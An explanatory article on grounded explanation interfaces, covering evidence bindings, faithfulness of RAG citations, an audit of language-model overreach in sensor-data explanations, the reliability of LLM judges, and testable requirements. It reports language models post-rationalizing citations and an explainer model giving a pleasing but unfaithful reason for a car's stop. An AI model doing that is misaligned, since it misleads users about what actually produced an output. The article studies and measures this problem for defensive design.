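# Explanation interfaces whose claims are grounded in system evidence

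## What is a grounded explanation?

An explanation interface is the part of a computer system that shows a person why the system produced an output, in text, graphics or dialogue. Examples include a bank's web page that lists the reasons for refusing a loan and the numbered source links under an AI search engine's answer. Research on explainable AI (XAI), which develops methods for making the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people, uses a narrower term, "explanation user interface". The review *Explanation User Interfaces* (2025) traces the idea of a layer between the explaining algorithm and the user to DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. It also repeats Chromik and Butz's definition, which covers the outputs of an XAI system that a user can directly interact with. The wider sense is more useful now because a language model can write an explanation without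 using an XAI method.

*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 articles, notes that researchers often use explainability, interpretability, understandability and transparency interchangeably. A few precise terms are enough to discuss grounding, and one example can illustrate most of them. Suppose a sleep app tells its user, "You slept four hours on Tuesday, probably because of stress."

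A *claim* is one statement in an explanation that someone can check on its own. The sentence makes two claims, one about the four hours and one about the stress. The *evidence record* is the stored data, source passages, logs and measurements that someone can check claims against. For the app, this is mainly the wristband's readings for Tuesday night. A *binding* is a machine-readable link from a claim, or from a value in it, to an item in that record. The app has a binding if the figure "four" is tagged with the identifier of a row in the sleep log, so that tapping the figure opens the row. *Provenance* is the recorded history of where a piece of data or text came from and what happened to it. In this example, the row came from a motion sensor, the app filled a forty-minute gap, and a server rounded the total.

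A claim is *grounded* if it goes no further than its linked evidence warrants. "Four hours" is grounded if the readings add up to four hours. "Because of stress" is not, since the wristband measured movement. The fault is hard to see because the user may well have been stressed. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, call this *epistemic overreach*, where an explanation implies more than the available evidence can justify, even if nothing in it is plainly false. Adding "probably" doesn't fix the problem, because the stated cause still has no evidence behind it. An interface can instead label each claim with an *evidence status*: observed, weakly suggested, affected by missing data or impossible to conclude.

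### Claims about the world, the user's data and the system

What counts as enough evidence depends on what the claim is about.

A claim about the world, such as "Sales fell last quarter, according to the annual report," needs a passage in the report from which it follows, and enough provenance to show that this is the right report for the right year. A link to the passage shows what the report contains but not whether the report is accurate, so an answer can be false even when its citation is correct.

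"You slept four hours" is a claim about the user's data. The evidence for it is the data record, the calculation that turned readings into a total, and some account of what the sensor missed. A wristband produces readings even when it is left on a bedside table. Outside sources are of little help, and Zhu and colleagues point out that the user often has no independent record to compare with the app's.

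Other claims are about the system, such as "We refused the loan because of your debt." The evidence for such a claim has to concern how the system reached its decision. It might be the rule the system applied, or a test that changes only the debt figure. It can also be a *feature attribution*, a number for how much one input contributed to a model's output. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that recommends changing a drug dose and shows attributions of +0.12 for age, −0.08 for blood pressure and +0.15 for kidney function.

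One sentence can mix all of these, as the loan refusal does. It presupposes that the applicant's debt is high (a claim about the user's data), and it sounds reasonable because heavily indebted borrowers default more often (a claim about the world). Even if the bank documented both claims, the debt might not be why the software refused the loan. The software might have refused everyone in that postcode.

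Meske and colleagues base a design programme on a related distinction. In their account, conventional XAI explains how a model arrived at an output, while "Explanatory AI" explains why the output makes sense to a person in a given job or situation. For the same decision, a loan officer might need a feature-importance report for the regulator and a readable narrative for the applicant. Their interviews with six nursing staff and six AI experts are a small base of evidence, but the need is plausible. However, an applicant who reads why a refusal makes sense will take that as the bank's reason, which it may not be. Meske and colleagues require such narratives to be faithful and truthful, but leave open how a designer would ensure this.

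### Support and faithfulness

Support and faithfulness therefore need to be assessed separately. A claim is *supported* if there is evidence that justifies believing it, and a stated reason is *faithful* if it is one that actually produced the output.

*A Survey of Explainable AI* (Gomes, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a self-driving car that stops whenever it rains because its model is faulty. A second model explains the car's behaviour, and its training rewarded explanations that people like. People expect cars to stop at red lights, so the second model reports a red light. Suppose we add to this example that the light really was red. The camera image would then support the claim about the light, but the explanation would still be unfaithful, because the car stopped for the rain. The passenger would have no warning that the car will also stop at a green light when it rains.

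The same gap exists in systems that cite sources. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program fetches documents related to a question, and a language model writes an answer with those documents in its input, usually with citations. But the model can also answer from facts it absorbed in training, known as its parametric memory. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) uses the question of Germany's capital as an example. One retrieved document states that the capital is Berlin, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the first document. It may have read the answer there, or it may have already known the answer and then looked for a document that agreed, which the paper calls post-rationalization. The output is identical in both cases. A reader would see a sign of post-rationalization only if the model instead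 cited the nightlife document because the word "Berlin" occurs in it.

One definition of a faithful citation has three conditions: the document is among those retrieved, it supports the statement, and it had a causal effect on the statement. A citation can fail because it points to a document that supports the statement but did not influence it, or to one that the model used but that does not contain the statement. Some papers use "answer faithfulness" to mean only support.

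Researchers cannot tell from the text alone how often a supported answer carries an unfaithful citation, so they edit the documents and ask again. Wallat and colleagues tested a single model and reported that up to 57% of its citations were post-rationalized. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on a smaller open model with a stricter count. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. They then copied four words of that answer onto the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and reran the question. The answer stayed the same, but the model now cited the cartoon summary, even though the Ledger article was still there. Citations moved in this way for 14.0% and 14.8% of claims on two question sets drawn from Wikipedia, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on a set drawn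 from the web. These rates may be too low, because the experiment detects citations that follow surface wording, and a citation that doesn't move could still have been added after the fact.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether models' answers came from the retrieved passages. They took a value that appeared in both the answer and the passages, typically a date, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked again. An answer that gave the false value came from the passages, and one that repeated the original came from memory. Across six small open models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers they could classify came from memory, and within one model family the share tended to rise with model size. The share also depended on how far the false date was from the original: for one model, it was 4.6% when the date was off by two to five years and 16.3%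 when it was off by more than a century. The four models with at least three billion parameters included a citation in 89% to 100% of the answers that came from memory, about as often as in the rest. These percentages can't be assumed to hold for today's largest commercial systems, which none of the three papers measured.

Abbas and colleagues add that automatic support checks, which judge whether one text follows from another, did no better than chance at identifying answers the model had given from memory. They attribute this to the structure of the problem, since a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so agreement doesn't show whether the answer came from the document. This is right for unedited documents. In the experiment, though, the edited passage contradicted the remembered answer, and a good support check should have detected that, so part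 of the result seems to come from weak checkers.

When a claim about the world is correct and the cited source supports it, whether the model actually used that source matters less than the word "unfaithful" suggests. A reader who opens the document and finds that Berlin is the capital has good reason to believe it, however the model reached the answer. The harm is to readers who don't open the document and take the citation as a sign that the system consulted something. Wallat and colleagues worry most about law and medicine, where checking a long document is hard work and few readers will do it. Faithfulness matters more for claims about the system itself. "We refused the loan because of your debt" is a claim about what produced the refusal, so evidence supports it only if that evidence bears on whether the debt actually led to the refusal.

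### From printed rules to free prose

MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s with an early explanation interface, identified likely infections and suggested treatments by chaining together if-then rules. Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977), in *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems*, argued that experts would more readily accept such a program if it could explain its actions. When MYCIN requested a fact about the patient, the doctor could type WHY. As *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* recounts, the program interpreted this as asking which rule contained the current goal and what conclusion that rule would serve. It then showed the rule in English. Because the explanation came from the same rules the program reasoned with, it was almost guaranteed to be faithful to that reasoning.

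MYCIN had no account of why its rules were right. One rule linked living in California's San Joaquin Valley to a particular type of infection, but the program held no representation of the reason for that link, as the literature review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) observes. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981), Swartout argued that a program that translates its code or execution trace into English can describe what it did, but cannot justify it unless a programmer has written the justification in advance. This is because the knowledge behind the rules is needed only while someone is writing the program and never enters the code. Sovrano and Vitali criticized pre-written text as well. In *From Philosophy to Interfaces* (2021), they drew on the philosopher Peter Achinstein to argue that filling in the blanks of a fixed template is not explaining at all.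 They extended a static explanation of a credit decision with interactive answers taken from documents. This gives the applicant far more to read, but much of it is about credit in general and little of it is about the model that made the decision.

Neural networks don't follow explicit rules, so they left no readable trace to translate into an explanation. Researchers turned to approximations, using small decision trees that imitate a network and feature attributions such as those of the widely used methods LIME and SHAP. They also began to study how well these attributions reflect the network's computation. Language models later made explanation templates unnecessary. They can produce a fluent reason for any output of any system, pitched at any reader, though some researchers deny that they can explain even their own outputs. Unlike MYCIN, which could show the rule it had used but not defend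 it, a language model can defend a rule that no system ran.

### A score for the text, or a property of the system

When an explanation is free text, the obvious way to check it is to score it after it is written. Zhu and colleagues list a number of methods for this. FActScore splits a text into small factual claims and checks each against evidence. SAFE does much the same for long answers, using a search engine to find the evidence. Grounding in this sense is a score given to finished text. Such scores help developers compare two models or find out whether a new version is worse, but they do little for users. If 95% of an app's claims are supported on a test set, a user still can't tell whether a particular claim, such as one about last Tuesday, is supported.

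Grounding can also be a property of the system that produces and displays the text. For example, two sleep apps might both show the sentence "You slept four hours." In the first, a language model read the log and happened to copy the figure correctly. In the second, the program inserts the figure from the log, keeps a link to it, and shows no duration if the log is empty. A scorer that reads only the text must give both sentences the same mark, even though the first app might still state a duration on a night when the wristband's battery died. The second app's grounding depends on things outside the text: a record that still exists when someone wants to check it, links between claims and evidence that are created along with the text, and a display that treats claims without evidence differently from claims with it.

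The contrast is not absolute. A checker that runs before display and can withhold a sentence is part of the system. A system that uses bindings throughout can still bind a figure to the wrong night.

Zhu and colleagues make the most direct case for the system view. After auditing 14,922 machine-written explanations of unusual days in students' sensor data, they conclude that grounding is a design requirement for explanation interfaces as well as a property of model output. They propose that an interface separate what the sensors observed, what was missing, what the data weakly suggest and what nobody can conclude from them, and that it let users correct an account that does not match their experience. The proposal comes from an audit of text, and they did not build such an interface or test one with users. They also concede that an explanation that stays within its evidence may still be incomplete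 or unhelpful. Their data come only from personal sensing, but the reasoning seems to apply more widely because it rests on partial evidence and a reader who cannot check the explanation, and a refused loan applicant is in much the same position.

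## Why is it not enough to instruct or check the model that writes the explanation?

A developer can try to get grounded explanations without redesigning anything. The prompt can instruct the model to keep to the evidence, and a second program can check the text before the user sees it. Both measures help, but the audit by Zhu and colleagues shows that an instruction removes only part of the overreach.

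### An audit of 14,922 explanations

The audit used three datasets of sensor readings and self-reports from US college students. StudentLife covers 48 students over one ten-week term, GLOBEM covers 497 over four years, and CollegeExperience covers 215 over several years. In each dataset, the researchers looked for anomalous days, when a student's activity, sleep or self-reported mood fell at least one standard deviation below that student's recent average. They sampled 829 such days and took the readings from each one and the two days before it.

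They then prepared three nested sets of evidence for every day, so that each model explained the same day with more evidence each time. The smallest set contained only activity, sleep and mood. The middle one added signs of interaction, such as conversations, calls and phone use. The largest added context, which was calendar events, classes and deadlines for StudentLife, and location and the university's term dates for the other two datasets.

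They also wrote two prompts. The open prompt asked what may have contributed to the anomalous day. It included mild reminders to separate observations from interpretations and to flag weak evidence, so even the less restrictive prompt gave the model some guidance. The bounded prompt turned the reminders into rules. The model had to use only the listed evidence, propose no cause that it could not trace to the data, treat blank values as missing, hedge when evidence was sparse and keep events in order. Three small models wrote the explanations: Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. Combining 829 days, three amounts of evidence, two prompts and three models gave 14,922 texts.

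Another model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored them. It received the evidence and the explanation and answered sixteen yes-or-no questions, each about one form of epistemic overreach:

- Three concern causes: naming an unsupported cause, treating something that merely happened at the same time as a cause, and inventing a mechanism.
- Three concern missing context, such as reading a gap in the data as a sign that nothing happened.
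- Three concern confidence, such as presenting a guess as established.
- Four concern timing, such as placing events in the wrong order.
- Three concern diagnosis, such as inferring an illness or a state of mind.

The overreach score is the number of "yes" answers divided by sixteen. For example, one StudentLife participant had almost no recorded activity on 21 April 2013 and slept 13.86 hours, more than usual. Given the bounded prompt and the middle amount of evidence, Llama wrote that the reason could not be determined conclusively, but still offered interpretations. The judge marked five items, for a score of 5/16, or about 0.31: an unsupported cause, an assumption about unobserved context, overstated certainty, an overgeneralized conclusion and an inferred condition. For another student with very low activity and a long sleep, GPT-5-nano scored 0/16 because it described the readings,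 compared them with the days before and named no cause.

The mean scores, with the open prompt first and the bounded prompt second, were:

| Model | StudentLife | GLOBEM | CollegeExperience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.121 → 0.066 | 0.054 → 0.042 | 0.090 → 0.060 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.170 → 0.148 | 0.155 → 0.127 | 0.137 → 0.128 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.214 → 0.080 | 0.207 → 0.080 | 0.200 → 0.082 |
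| All three | 0.168 → 0.098 | 0.139 → 0.083 | 0.142 → 0.090 |

A mean of 0.168 corresponds to 2.7 marked items per explanation, and 0.098 to 1.6. These scores look low partly because four of the rubric's sixteen items concern timing, which the models almost never got wrong, so nearly all the marks fall on the other twelve.

Unsupported causes were the most common fault. Under the open prompt, the judge marked 39% of the cause items in StudentLife, 30% in GLOBEM and 33% in CollegeExperience. The rates were 23% to 26% for confidence, 17% to 22% for diagnosis and below 4% for missing context. Typically, a model described the day correctly and then added a reason that was not in the data.

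More evidence did not reliably help. In StudentLife, the open-prompt score barely changed across the three amounts of evidence (0.170, 0.167 and 0.168). It fell from 0.164 to 0.125 in GLOBEM and from 0.165 to 0.102 in CollegeExperience, but Llama and Qwen account for those falls. GPT-5-nano scored slightly higher with the most evidence than with the least in all three datasets. Zhu and colleagues suggest that rich context gives models material for stories. A deadline close to a night of poor sleep makes it easier to write about exam stress, but it doesn't show that the deadline caused the poor sleep.

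The bounded prompt reduced GPT-5-nano's score by about 60% in every dataset, but Qwen's by only 6% to 18% (lower is better). A developer therefore can't assume that a prompt that works on one model will work on its replacement. In a few conditions, the prompt made Llama's score worse. The largest relative rise was 67%, in CollegeExperience with the most evidence, but that was a change from 0.016 to 0.026, or about one extra mark in every six explanations, which is too small to show that instructions backfire.

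### Why "may suggest stress" is not grounded

The bounded prompt forbids the model from naming causes it can't trace to the data, but recommends the phrase "may suggest" when evidence is sparse. The sentence "Your low activity may suggest stress" uses the recommended phrase but still names a cause the model can't trace to the data.

In its weakest sense, "may" only means that nothing rules stress out. This is true of almost any day, and equally true of flu, a long film or a wristband left in a drawer, so the user learns nothing about this particular day. But most people will take the sentence to mean that stress is more likely than the explanations the app left out. That claim needs evidence that favours stress over the alternatives. If the evidence record contains none, the claim is unsupported even with the hedge.

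Some hedges are good, such as "You slept about four hours, though the wristband recorded nothing between two and three." The record contains the reason for the uncertainty, and the user can take the gap into account.

A low reading may have no particular cause. If a student's daily readings roughly follow a bell curve, about one day in six will fall more than a standard deviation below average even if nothing unusual happened. A model prompted to explain one of those days will still tend to supply a cause.

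### How well do checks on the finished text work?

An entailment model predicts whether one text follows from another. Early checkers such as SummaC and AlignScore worked roughly this way, and MiniCheck later showed that a small model trained on synthetic examples could match GPT-4. A general language model can also act as the judge, as Claude did in the audit. Either kind of checker can check the whole explanation at once or split it into atomic facts, the short single statements used by FActScore and similar methods. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reported that both trained detectors and language-model judges still had difficulty identifying unsupported text.

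Models that check claims against sources still make many errors in late 2026. LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark, contains 29,320 claims, each with a source document and a human verdict on whether the document supports it. The benchmark ranks checkers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. Guessing gives 50%. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, reported 79.51% for a system they sell and 79.45% for the best published competitor, effectively a tie. They also tested two commercial models used alone. Each accepted 88% to 89% of the supported claims but rejected only about two-thirds of the unsupported ones.

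Suppose an app produces 1,000 sentences, of which 100 are unsupported, and filters them with a checker that rejects 67% of unsupported sentences and accepts 89% of supported ones. The checker blocks 67 unsupported sentences and lets 33 through. It also blocks 99 supported sentences, so most of what it removes is supported. The share of unsupported sentences on screen falls from 10% to about 4%. Loosening the filter would keep more of the supported sentences but also let more unsupported ones through.

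Splitting a text into parts changes which errors a checker makes. Hobbs and Hinson built a system that asks several models questions about each part of a claim. On summaries of long news articles, it caught 33 of 57 unsupported claims, while one of its component models alone caught 21. Many of the extra catches came from reading a summary sentence by sentence and finding one wrong detail. On claims from Wikipedia, though, the system accepted only 71% of the supported ones, while the single model accepted 88%. The system often rejected claims over a fair paraphrase or a trivial missing detail. Part of the difference comes from using several models, so these figures don't isolate the effect of splitting.

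Splitting an explanation into claims carries an extra risk, which is that the causal link can be lost. "You slept badly because your deadline was close" mentions a bad night and a close deadline, and both may be in the record. If the splitter produces only those two facts, both pass, but nobody has checked whether the deadline caused the bad night. The splitter has to keep the causal link as a separate claim.

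Language-model judges do very well on some tasks. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) reported that a GPT-5-mini judge agreed with human labels on 99% of samples for short factual questions. In *MonperrusBench* (2026), Monperrus used his own biography as the answer key and found that leading models could identify known errors with an F1 score of 0.93, where 1 means no misses or false alarms. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), Gemini-3 Flash missed none of the 46 claims that one human annotator considered unsupported, and GPT-5.2 missed one.

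Another annotator's agreement with the judges was less consistent, ranging from 80.4% to 90.2%. GPT-5.2 flagged twelve claims that this annotator accepted, apparently because the model applied a stricter standard to overstatement. This matters here because overreach is largely overstatement. Careful people can disagree about whether "your routine seems disrupted" goes too far for three days of step counts, whereas whether a biography gives the wrong birthplace has a definite answer.

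The choice of judge can therefore change the reported error rate. *EJAI* (2026), a paper on an AI tool for public debate about data centres, compared two models and four researchers on a sample of 185 claims. GPT-4o flagged 3.8% as unsupported and GPT-6 Astra flagged 13.5%, while 9.5% of the human labels were "unsupported". Both models agreed with the humans about as often as the humans agreed with each other (90.0% and 85.1%, against 88.6%), yet GPT-6 Astra flagged more than three times as many claims as GPT-4o. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), five recent models judged the answers that two small models gave as a dental hygiene coach. The judges' flag rates for hallucination ranged from 3.5% to 39%. Part of this range reflects differences between the two sets of answers, but without labels from dental experts there was no way to tell whether the strictest judge was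 catching real errors or flagging too much.

Using several judges helps less than expected, because they often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this with a standard approximation, in which *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation *ρ* carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, *ρ* was 0.56, so the three were worth 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 independent judges. Their task was to pick the better of two responses, and the correlation might be different for checks of grounding. Still, if three judges from three companies agree that an explanation is fine, their agreement is probably weaker evidence than it seems.

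### What a checker cannot recover

All of these checkers need evidence to compare the claim with. The audit of sensor explanations was possible because the researchers had kept the evidence behind each text, along with a summary of what was missing. If an app sends readings to a model, displays the reply and discards the input, no one can later establish whether the reply was grounded.

A more capable checker doesn't make up for missing evidence. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, reports that models judging claims from memory scored only about 0.1 to 0.3 on a version of F1 averaged over the possible verdicts. It concludes that better performance depended more on curated evidence than on smarter models. People can assemble such evidence for claims about the world, but the only evidence about one person's sleep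 last Tuesday may be readings that the app has discarded.

Saving the model's input isn't enough either. In one GLOBEM case, a day flagged for poor sleep had a processed sleep value of 25.67 hours. That is longer than a day, so something presumably went wrong before the number reached the model. GPT-5-nano described the value as anomalous and suggested possible causes, which the judge marked as overreach. The rubric has no item for a faulty value in the record, and the judge was instructed not to use outside knowledge. A checker with the same rubric and instructions would accept "You slept 25.67 hours" as fully supported. To find the error, someone needs the raw readings and a record of how the total was produced.

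Claims about the system are even harder to check. A loan applicant's file can confirm the size of a debt, but not that the debt led to the refusal. That can be checked later only if the bank recorded the rule it applied or what it would need to rerun the decision.

### How far can the audit be trusted?

The bounded prompt cut overreach by about 40%, and by about 60% for one model, with almost no extra effort. Any team that builds an explanation interface should start with such a prompt. But explanations written with it still averaged 1.3 to 1.6 marked items, and it reduced overconfident wording less consistently than unsupported causes and diagnoses. Zhu and colleagues tried only one version of the prompt, and a better one might do more.

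The rubric is arguably also unfair to the models, because the open prompt asked what *may* have contributed, and a list of guesses is a natural reply. Some users might welcome guesses as a starting point for thinking about their week. This objection somewhat weakens the rubric as a measure of model quality, but it does much less to defend the interface. If designers invite users to ask "why?" about data that can't support an answer, most models will guess, and the designers have to decide whether to present those guesses as findings.

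The numbers depend on an automated judge, Claude. Each row it scored included a field naming the prompt behind the explanation, so it may have scored texts labeled "evidence-bounded" more leniently. Two of the paper's co-authors also scored a random sample of 100 explanations and agreed on 75% of them about whether any overreach was present. This tests whether people can apply the rubric consistently, but it doesn't settle whether Claude was biased, because it doesn't compare their scores with Claude's. The 75% is also modest, since the two raters would have agreed by chance on 50% if both had found overreach in half the sample, and on 68% if both had found it in 80%.

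The two raters' scores correlated strongly (0.817), but their scores for the same explanation differed by 0.091 on average, which is more than the bounded prompt's mean effect in any of the three datasets (0.052 to 0.070). Averaging over thousands of paired texts largely removes random differences of that size, but not a consistent bias in the judge. The safest findings are that the bounded prompt helps and that unsupported causes are the main fault. The absolute level of overreach is much less certain, and a different judge could plausibly have given an estimate half or twice as large.

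### Would larger models change the picture?

Nobody appears to have repeated the audit with a large 2026 model. Among the models audited, size did not reliably predict overreach. The three-billion-parameter Llama overreached least, possibly because its explanations added less to the readings, and GPT-5-nano overreached most under the open prompt. But GPT-5-nano also improved most with the bounded prompt. If that is because it follows instructions better, the largest current models could do better still.

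The nearest evidence comes from tests of whether models stay within a document, and it is mixed. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* lists grounding scores of 69.6% for GPT-5, 69.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 62.1% for Claude 4.5 Opus, all large models from late 2025 or shortly before. Hobbs and Hinson cite an October 2026 leaderboard from the company Vectara, which measures how often summaries contain unsupported material. The rate was 6.5% to 19.2% for the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, compared with 5.6% for GPT-4.1, from April 2025. Gemini 4 Argon did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro (12.1% against 7.0%). Automated judges produce these figures too, so small differences between models mean little, but there is no sign that the problem has disappeared in newer models.

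Summarizing a document is also an easier test than explaining a bad night, because the document contains the information needed for the summary. A large model with strict instructions might well learn to write "the data do not show why" whenever that is true, but it can't mention a forty-minute gap in the readings if the app filled the gap before sending it the total.

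## How can grounding be written as a requirement that can be tested?

The requirement "Explanations must be grounded in the data" is too vague to test, even though most teams would accept it. One tester might pass the sentence "You moved less today, possibly because of stress" because the step count is right, while another might fail it because the claim about stress is unsupported.

Requirements too vague to test are a familiar problem in requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that deals with writing down what a system must do. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (Obaidi, Droste et al., 2026) describes a requirement for a maths app to offer explanations that make its interface easier to understand. It left out which parts of the interface were hard to understand, when an explanation should appear and how anyone could verify the result. "Grounded" has the same problem,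 and a definition alone won't solve it, because what counts as enough evidence differs from claim to claim.

### A specification by type of claim

A workable specification defines grounding for each type of claim the interface may make. For each type, it states what evidence counts, what check to run and what to display if the check fails.

"Admissible" here means roughly what it does in court, where a record can be true and still not count as evidence for a particular claim. For "We refused the loan because of your debt," a record of the rule the software applied is admissible, but the applicant's bank statement is not. If the bank has no record of the rule, the interface should withhold the reason and pass the case to a member of staff. For "Sales fell last quarter, according to the annual report," the admissible evidence is a passage in that report. If the claim doesn't follow from the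 passage, the interface can show the passage and leave out the claim.

The table specifies requirements for a sleep tracker that has flagged a low-activity day. The app counts steps with the user's phone, which should send one record every fifteen minutes. The thresholds are only examples, but a real team would have to choose some.

| Claim | Admissible evidence | Check | Display if the check fails |
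|---|---|---|---|
| "You walked 2,100 steps" | The phone's raw step records for this user and date | The records add up to the displayed figure | "No reliable step count for this day" |
| "This is below your usual" | Step records for at least 20 of the previous 28 days, covering the same hours as today's | Today's total is more than one standard deviation below the average | "Not enough data to compare" if days are lacking; otherwise no comparison |
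| "Phone data are missing for the evening" | The recording schedule and the list of records received | None of the 24 records due between 6 p.m. and midnight arrived | The hours that are actually missing, or nothing if there is no gap |
| "You were stressed" | None | No check can pass, so the app always blocks the claim | "The data do not show why" |

The phrase "covering the same hours" is needed because an app that compares whole days can report missing data as low activity. Suppose this user averages 6,400 steps a day, with a standard deviation of 1,900. A day of 2,100 steps is far below the cut-off of 4,500, so the app will flag it. But the phone sent nothing after 6 p.m., and this user does most of their walking in the evening. By 6 p.m. they average 3,000 steps, with a standard deviation of 1,200, which puts the cut-off at 1,800. The 2,100 steps are above that cut-off, so the flag would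 be misleading even though the records and arithmetic behind it are correct.

The gap affects the step count too. The phone recorded 2,100 steps up to 6 p.m., and the user may have walked another 3,000 afterwards. Checking each claim in isolation will miss this, so the specification should require the app to change the wording to "at least 2,100 steps, recorded up to 6 p.m." when the missing-data check finds a gap.

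The specification must also require raw records as the evidence. If an earlier program has replaced missing records with zeros, the data appear to show an evening without movement, and the missing-data check doesn't detect the gap. A plausibility limit guards against a similar problem and would have stopped the 25.67 hours of sleep that appeared in the audit by Zhu and colleagues.

### Why the stress claim has no way through

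The rule blocks "You were stressed" because this evidence record does not support the claim, although a user can be stressed on a quiet day. Different evidence would allow different claims. If the user had written "stressed" in the app's diary, the app could display "You noted that you felt stressed." If a wristband calculated a stress score from heart rate, the app could display the score and the maker's definition of it. Neither record would show that stress caused the low step count, so the rule would still block a causal claim.

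A list of permitted claim types is a safer way to implement the block than a list of forbidden words. A filter for "stress" would let through "You seem to have had a lot on your mind." With a permitted list, the app withholds any sentence that it can't match to an entry in the specification. This is easy when the app fills in fixed sentences. It is much harder when a language model writes freely, because a program then has to sort the model's sentences into types and will make mistakes.

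An app that always displays "The data do not show why" would satisfy strict blocking, because it never makes an ungrounded claim. The specification therefore also needs to state what the app must show. If complete step records exist, the app must show the count. If a comparison is possible and the result is below the cut-off, the app must show that result.

Written out in the usual form, the entry for the step count might become two requirements:

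- When the app displays a step count, it shall display the sum of the raw step records for that user and date.
- When no raw step records exist for that date, the app shall display "No reliable step count for this day."

Each covers a single behaviour, states when it applies and has a result that a tester can observe.

### What requirements research offers

Those qualities are among the ten properties in Obaidi and colleagues' guideline. To develop it, they screened 70 papers, drew candidate properties from eight sources, interviewed three developers and asked 20 practitioners which properties were most useful. The ten include unambiguity, verifiability, singularity (one aspect per requirement) and completeness. The guideline gives an instruction for each property. For completeness, the writer has to state the actor, the trigger, the system's behaviour and the expected outcome.

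They also built a tool in which GPT-4o-mini drafts a requirement from a user's complaint, scores it on each property and suggests corrections. Six practitioners each wrote three requirements by hand and then three with the tool. Average writing time fell by 23.5%, from 1 minute 51 seconds to 1 minute 25 seconds, which was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). Eighteen developers then rated the requirements, and their ratings showed no significant difference between the two methods in how well written the requirements were or how much they would help with implementation.

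These studies provide little evidence about whether the guideline itself works, because participants had it in both conditions and the comparison measures only what the tool adds. Participants also always used the tool second, so some of the time saved may be due to practice.

For grounding, the guideline's bigger limitation is that it leaves out correctness. The surveyed practitioners ranked correctness among the most important properties, but Obaidi and colleagues excluded it because nobody can judge from a requirement's text whether it meets the real need. That is reasonable for a writing guide, but it means that "The app shall display the user's most likely source of stress within two seconds" could do well on most of the ten properties, even though no app could satisfy it truthfully.

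*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) sets out requirements for self-explainable systems, which explain their own behaviour. Correctness is central to the paper, and one requirement is that an explanation must be deducible from provably correct system models and context models. A system model describes how the system works, and a context model describes its surroundings and users.

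The running example is a smart coffee machine. Bob tries several times to order a coffee and gives up, and later he gets a notification on his phone that the order failed because the machine was still cleaning itself. Suppose the machine's design includes a rule that it rejects orders during cleaning, and its log has an entry for a cleaning cycle that was running when Bob ordered. The explanation follows from the rule and the log entry together. The claim "Bob gave up because he was impatient" doesn't follow from any information in the machine.

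Applied to the sleep tracker, this requirement allows the step count but blocks the stress claim, since nobody has a provably correct model of the user's state of mind. Taken literally, it would also block almost any claim about a person or the outside world. Such claims rely on context models, which Leue and colleagues concede can't be completely correct because they always simplify. They are more confident about system models, arguing that an engineered system corresponds to a model from the start. That is true of a coffee machine, and a neural network's weights also describe it exactly, but nobody can deduce from those weights, in steps a person could follow, that debt was the reason for a refusal.

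Leue and colleagues also propose making correctness part of the definition of an explanation, so that a false account wouldn't count as one. That seems unhelpful for auditors, who need to be able to report that a system gave a false explanation. The requirements are supported only by a literature analysis and two imagined traffic scenarios, and nobody has tested them on a working system.

In *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*, Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026) argue that the requirement "the model shall be interpretable" can't be verified directly, so they break it down into requirements to save particular records. For a simple regression model, which fits a straight line to data, the development pipeline has to save the training data, the test data, the preparation steps and the fitted line. A tester can then look to confirm that each of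 these was saved.

They then rebuilt the model in Excel from the saved records. They removed the empty data points, standardized the input variable and fitted the line again, which gave the same function as the original code. Rebuilding the model is a much better test than confirming that files exist, because it fails if the records are incomplete or wrong.

Their other experiment used a classifier that predicts whether a person has a high income from features such as age, education and weekly working hours. They couldn't rebuild its behaviour by hand, so they saved counterfactual explanations, which are changes to the inputs that would have produced a different prediction. The requirement is only that the pipeline saves these explanations. A stricter requirement would be that applying each saved change to the inputs changes the classifier's prediction.

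A pipeline could save every record on such a list while the interface displays an invented reason, because the method establishes only that evidence exists, not that the explanation uses it. The records were also saved imperfectly. The tool had no proper place for preparation steps, so Vonderhaar and colleagues had to store them as model parameters.

*Explanation Ontology* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2020) is the closest precedent for a specification by claim type. It describes nine types of explanation and the conditions for producing each. An ontology is a machine-readable description of the kinds of things in a field and how they relate, so a program can look up what each type of explanation requires. A trace-based explanation, which lists the steps a system took, requires a record of those steps. A contrastive explanation, such as why a system recommended drug B over drug A, requires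 both options and the facts that favoured or ruled out each. A scientific explanation requires evidence from studies or another rigorous method.

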